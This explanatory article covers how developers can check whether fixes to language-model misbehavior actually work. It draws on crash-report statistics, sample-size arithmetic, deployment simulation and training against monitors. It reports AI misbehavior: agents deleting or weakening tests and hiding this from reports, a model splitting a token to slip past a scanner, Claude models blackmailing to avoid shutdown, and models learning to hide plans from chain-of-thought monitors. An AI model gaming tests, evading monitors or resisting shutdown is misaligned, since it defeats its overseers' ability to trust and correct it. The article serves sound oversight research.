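A software vendor can usually tell whether it has fixed a crash by checking whether computers running the repaired version still report it. This is harder with a language model, because the number of flagged interactions can fall even if the model behaves no better. The failure may have changed form, the detector may no longer recognize it, or different people may be using the model.

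### Closing a crash case

Programmers repair the fault, ship a patch and watch whether new crash reports keep arriving in the same bucket. They also add a regression test that, after every code change, runs the program on the input that used to crash it.

The total number of reports is a poor guide at first, because users install a patch at different times. Suppose a bug in version 2.1 of the invoice program caused 2,000 reports a day from a million users. A month after the patch, the figures are:

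| Version | Users | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 200,000 | 400 |
| 2.2 (patched) | 800,000 | 0 |

The total has fallen by 80%, but the convincing evidence is that version 2.2 has produced no reports. If the patch had done nothing, that version would produce about 1,600 a day. Windows includes the version in each bucket's label, so those reports would go into a new bucket, and the old one would shrink whether or not the patch worked. The programmer therefore has to look for the same function among the new version's buckets.

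Microsoft also uses crash reports to deliver fixes. Its servers link buckets to known solutions, and *Debugging in the (Very) Large* says that 47% of crash reports from the Windows kernel lead the user to an update or a workaround. Nearly half of these kernel reports therefore concerned problems with a known remedy. Microsoft tracks how far an update has spread by the drop in reports of the repaired bug and by how often the new version appears in reports of other bugs.

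One maker of device drivers started using the system in May 2007 and dealt with its 20 most reported problems in 30 days. Within five months, its share of all kernel crashes had fallen from 7.6% to 3.8%. If other vendors' crashes stayed constant, its own fell by about 52%.

The developer of a hosted chatbot has an advantage here, since it can replace the model on its own servers without waiting for users to install anything.

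### Where a fix can push the behavior

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* names alignment of the model, sandboxing (isolating it from other systems), blocking safeguards and monitoring as its means of control. For the agent that deleted a failing refund test, a developer has at least five options:

| Fix | Example | What may happen instead |
|---|---|---|
| Change the instructions | "Never delete a test" | The agent weakens the test |
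| Add a classifier | Block reports of success that mention a deleted test | The agent leaves the deletion out of its report |
| Restrict the tools | Make test files read-only | The agent writes refund code that recognizes the test and returns the expected number |
| Train the model further | Reward it for leaving tests alone | The agent behaves well with tests and cheats on other tasks |
| Withdraw the model | Return to the previous version | Users get the previous version's failures back |

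The third kind of displacement has happened in practice. OpenAI describes a model for long tasks that tried to get other systems' private solutions from an evaluation server. A scanner blocked the attempt because it contained an authentication token. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them while its program was running, so the whole token was never visible to the scanner.

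OpenAI responded with a monitor that follows the entire session and can pause it, among other changes. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi welcomes these controls but argues that developers now expect models to be misaligned and react only when the misalignment causes practical trouble. That is a fair reason to track the incident separately from the tendency behind it. If the new monitor reliably stops token theft, OpenAI can close that incident, but the model's tendency to work around obstacles is still an open case.

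### Measuring all the outcomes

A developer who counts only deleted tests won't notice if the agent starts weakening tests instead. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026) proposes running the same request many times before and after a change, and recording how often each outcome occurs.

In one experiment they asked a small Gemini model 50 times for the best music album ever. At the lowest of three randomness settings, it chose *The Dark Side of the Moon* in 90% of runs and *Abbey Road* in the other 10%. When the user first said that they didn't like *The Dark Side of the Moon*, its share fell to zero and *Abbey Road* rose to 86%. Calling the album "overrated" had much less effect, and it still won 74% of the time. Replacing one album with another is harmless, but the same thing could happen with two ways of cheating.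 Here are invented results for 100 replays of the refund session:

| Outcome | Before the new instruction | After |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs the code | 60 | 62 |
| Deletes the test | 25 | 2 |
| Weakens the test | 5 | 26 |
| Admits that it could not finish | 10 | 10 |

Deletions have fallen by 92%, but the two kinds of cheating together have only gone from 30 to 28. Garcia-Lorite and Merino summarize such a change with measures including the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the shares:

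```
distance = 1/2 × (|0.60 - 0.62| + |0.25 - 0.02|
                  + |0.05 - 0.26| + |0.10 - 0.10|)  =  0.23
```

The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sets of outcomes don't overlap. Garcia-Lorite and Merino suggest keeping the first distribution as a reference and recalculating the distance at intervals after release. This could reveal an unannounced change, and it works for customers who can reach a model only through a commercial service.

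The distance does not show whether a change is good, so somebody still has to look at the outcomes behind it. Chance also produces some distance, about 0.08 on average between two batches of 100 replays of an unchanged agent with these habits. The method also depends on sorting outcomes correctly. If the categories were only "test deleted" and "test passes", the weakened tests would look like successes.

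### Training on cases like the test

The most direct way to repair a model is to train it on examples of good behavior in the situations where it failed. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried this after earlier Claude models had blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. They tested Claude in invented dilemmas where it could reach a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime.

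They generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on answers in which the assistant resisted the temptation. They also tried a quite different set of examples, in which a user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice:

| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misaligned behavior in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, assistant resists | 30 million | 15% |
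| Similar dilemmas, assistant also reasons about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users in dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two rows show equally good results on the test. However, training on cases like the test did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits, whereas the model trained on giving advice did better in an older version of those audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on the artificial dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on the dilemmas.

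Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. After the training, the test no longer indicates whether the model has a broader problem. They consider direct training sensible for narrow faults, such as a particular trick for getting around a model's rules.

OpenAI had more success with tests based on real incidents. It reports that improving a model's results on them also made the model behave more safely in use, though it gives no figures. Those tests came from the kind of work the model was doing, so improvements were more likely to carry over. OpenAI also found that its models were bad at remembering instructions during long tasks, so it trained that more general skill too.

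In either case, the developer needs at least one measurement that it did not use to make the fix. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits, in which an auditor tries to provoke failures. If a developer has trained on the fixed tests, the audits can still provide a fairly independent check.

### How many interactions a comparison needs

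Live traffic is the most relevant evidence, but a rare failure takes a long time to measure. Suppose a developer wants to show that a fix has halved a failure from 10 to 5 cases per million interactions. The usual standard is 80% power at the 5% level. This means that the comparison has an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real, and a 5% chance of reporting a difference if nothing has changed. For rare events, the number of interactions needed on each side is approximately:

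```
     (1.96 + 0.84)² × (rate before + rate after)
n = ---------------------------------------------
             (rate before - rate after)²

  = 7.84 × 0.000015 / 0.000005²  =  4.7 million
```

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The developer therefore needs 4.7 million interactions from before the fix and as many from after it, which would contain about 47 and 24 cases. Other changes need very different numbers:

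| Change in the failure rate | Interactions needed on each side |
|---|---|
| 10 to 5 per thousand | 4,700 |
| 10 to 1 per million | 1.1 million |
| 10 to 5 per million | 4.7 million |
| 10 to 8 per million | 35 million |

A large chatbot handles 4.7 million messages in minutes, but a service with 50,000 sessions a day would need 94 days before the fix and another 94 after it to collect that many. At 10 cents each, reviewing all 9.4 million would cost $940,000, which is expensive even for a large developer.

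These figures assume perfect detection. If the detector has a recall of 60%, the developer needs 7.8 million interactions on each side of the fix. Ten false flags per million raise the requirement to 11 million even with perfect recall, and a false positive rate of 1% raises it to more than six billion. Somebody therefore has to check the flags and remove the false ones before the two periods are compared.

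### When the detector or the users change as well

Developers often update their detectors while they repair their models. If the true rate of misbehavior stays at 10 per million but the detector's recall falls from 80% to 40%, the recorded rate drops from 8 to 4 per million and the fix seems to have worked. Developers can avoid this error by running the same detector on conversations from before and after the fix, provided they still have the old ones.

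A fix changes the model, so the same detector may work differently afterward. A probe that detects cheating in the old model's activations may miss it in the new model's, and a reviewer model may be easier to fool if the new model writes better excuses. The developer should therefore measure the detector's recall again on cases from the new model.

A change in the mix of users can also make a fix look effective when it isn't, just as it can make a new version look worse than an equally reliable old one. Suppose coding sessions fail 18 times per million and ordinary chats fail twice per million, both before and after the fix. If coding drops from 50% to 20% of sessions, the overall rate falls from 10 to 5.2 per million. Weighting both periods' rates by the same mix, such as half coding and half chat, gives 10 per million each time, correctly showing no change. Randomly assigning users to the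 old and new versions would also work, but it would be hard to justify for a serious failure because some users would keep getting a model with a known fault.

Misbehavior rates drift even when the model stays the same. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) tracked several kinds of misbehavior across OpenAI's GPT-5 models. The typical variation while one model was in use was larger than the typical change from one model to the next, though the biggest changes came with new models. OpenAI was adjusting the models' instructions during this time, which may explain part of the drift. A modest drop after a fix is therefore weak evidence that the fix worked, unless the rate had been steady before.

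### Predicting the rate before release

Developers want to know whether a fix works before users depend on it, but test scores alone are a poor guide to the rate of misbehavior in live use and can err in either direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that six models did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real situations. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose changed the results substantially, and a false purpose had the opposite effect from the correct one. A good fix could therefore get a bad score because the model is wrong about the test's purpose.

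OpenAI's alternative is deployment simulation, in which the new model continues real conversations that people had with an older one. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) and the accompanying paper describe the procedure:

1. Take recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use them for improving its models, and automatically remove identifying details.
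2. Pick a user message at random and delete everything after it, including the old model's reply.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehavior, and have a grading model count the known kinds. The rates are the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading to real traffic and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as deceiving users about tools. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were the strictest test because OpenAI finalized them before looking at the live results, although it had changed the forecasting software after the model's release. Across all models, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 per 100,000, the forecast might have been 15 or 6.7.

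OpenAI also checked whether the method could predict if a behavior would become more or less common. It was right for 12 of the 13 behaviors (92%) whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual test, which uses difficult prompts that had caused trouble before, was right for 7 of the 13. With so few cases, the method's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to nearly 100%.

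For GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same was about as accurate overall as the simulation. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviors, but it did better on those whose rates changed substantially, where it was closer for 8 of 11. This is encouraging for checking fixes, since a fix is supposed to cause a substantial change.

The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. A developer who had just tried to fix this behavior would have thought it far rarer than it was. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been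 a factor of about 2.5.

Simulated conversations have a clear advantage over traditional tests because they look real. GPT-5.2 labeled 5.1% of simulated conversations, 5.4% of real ones, and nearly all traditional tests as evaluations.

Testing an agent also requires a simulated environment, because an unreleased model could do real damage with real tools. OpenAI used about 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions and had another model simulate the tools' responses. When the simulator had no extra information, a model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, after OpenAI gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some services.

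The method cannot measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, or 5 per million. If a fix reduces a failure from 10 to 5 cases per million, the repaired model is right at that limit. The method also covers only the model's next reply, so it can miss a failure that develops over several turns. Past conversations also may not resemble what people will ask of a more capable model.

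Outsiders can try it with public data, and the results are accurate enough for a rough check on a developer's claims. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

### Saved crashes and saved conversations

Deployment simulation resembles a regression test, since both give a new version old inputs. But a saved crash input usually sends the program down the same path, so one run can show whether the crash still happens, whereas a saved conversation has to be replayed many times to estimate how often the model misbehaves.

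Replaying only the sessions that went wrong makes it easy to overestimate a fix. Suppose a developer collects 100 sessions in which an agent deleted a test, and the agent would do so again in 10% of replays. If the developer replays each session once without changing the agent, it will delete a test in about ten of them, which looks like a 90% improvement over the original 100. The developer therefore has to replay the sessions with both the old and new versions and compare the two rates.

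Before restoring access to its model for long tasks, OpenAI replayed a small set of past incidents. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged that the ones they missed were all of low severity. It acknowledges that the model may not repeat its misbehavior in a replay. The severity grades also deserve some caution, since in one of the missed cases the model tried to stop every process it had permission to stop on a machine, and the command failed only because it timed out.

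### Training against a monitor

Flags seem like ideal training material, because each one identifies behavior that the developer wants less of. But if the developer penalizes a model whenever a monitor flags it, the model can avoid the penalty either by behaving well or by misbehaving in ways the monitor misses. Training reinforces both. An invented example with 10,000 training sessions shows the possible result:

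| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with cheating | 100 | 60 |
| Flagged by the monitor | 80 | 6 |
| Recall | 80% | 10% |

Cheating has fallen by 40%, but flags have fallen by more than 92% because the developer's fix also reduced the monitor's recall from 80% to 10%. If the developer corrects the six flags using the old recall, it will estimate 7.5 cases instead of the actual 60.

The danger is greatest for monitors that read the chain of thought, since a model may learn to stop writing down a plan while still carrying it out. Developers therefore try to keep the chain of thought hidden from graders, the programs that assign rewards, but they have made mistakes. OpenAI built an automatic check for such mistakes and found that graders had seen the chain of thought during some of its past training. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally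 grading CoT during RL”*, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic had made a similar mistake in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for several models, including Claude Opus 4.6.

OpenAI concluded that the mistake had probably done little harm. Access to the chain of thought had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores, and the models' reasoning remained about as useful to a monitor as before. Redwood Research mostly agreed but pointed out that these measurements could miss a rare change. If a model had mentioned a dangerous goal in one of every 1,000 affected attempts and learned to stop, the average scores would hardly have moved. Redwood estimated a roughly 3% chance that the training had suppressed something like this.

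Developers also measure how readable the reasoning is, so they can notice if it gets worse. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced tests for this and studied how the results change with more training. OpenAI now reports results in its models' safety documents and has published some of the tests for other developers to use.

But hiding the chain of thought from graders may not be enough. Redwood Research notes that rewarding a model only for its visible answers can still change how it reasons, and that a new model trained on an older one's output may inherit its habits. A developer can guard against this by keeping a second monitor out of training and having people read a random sample of sessions that neither monitor flagged.
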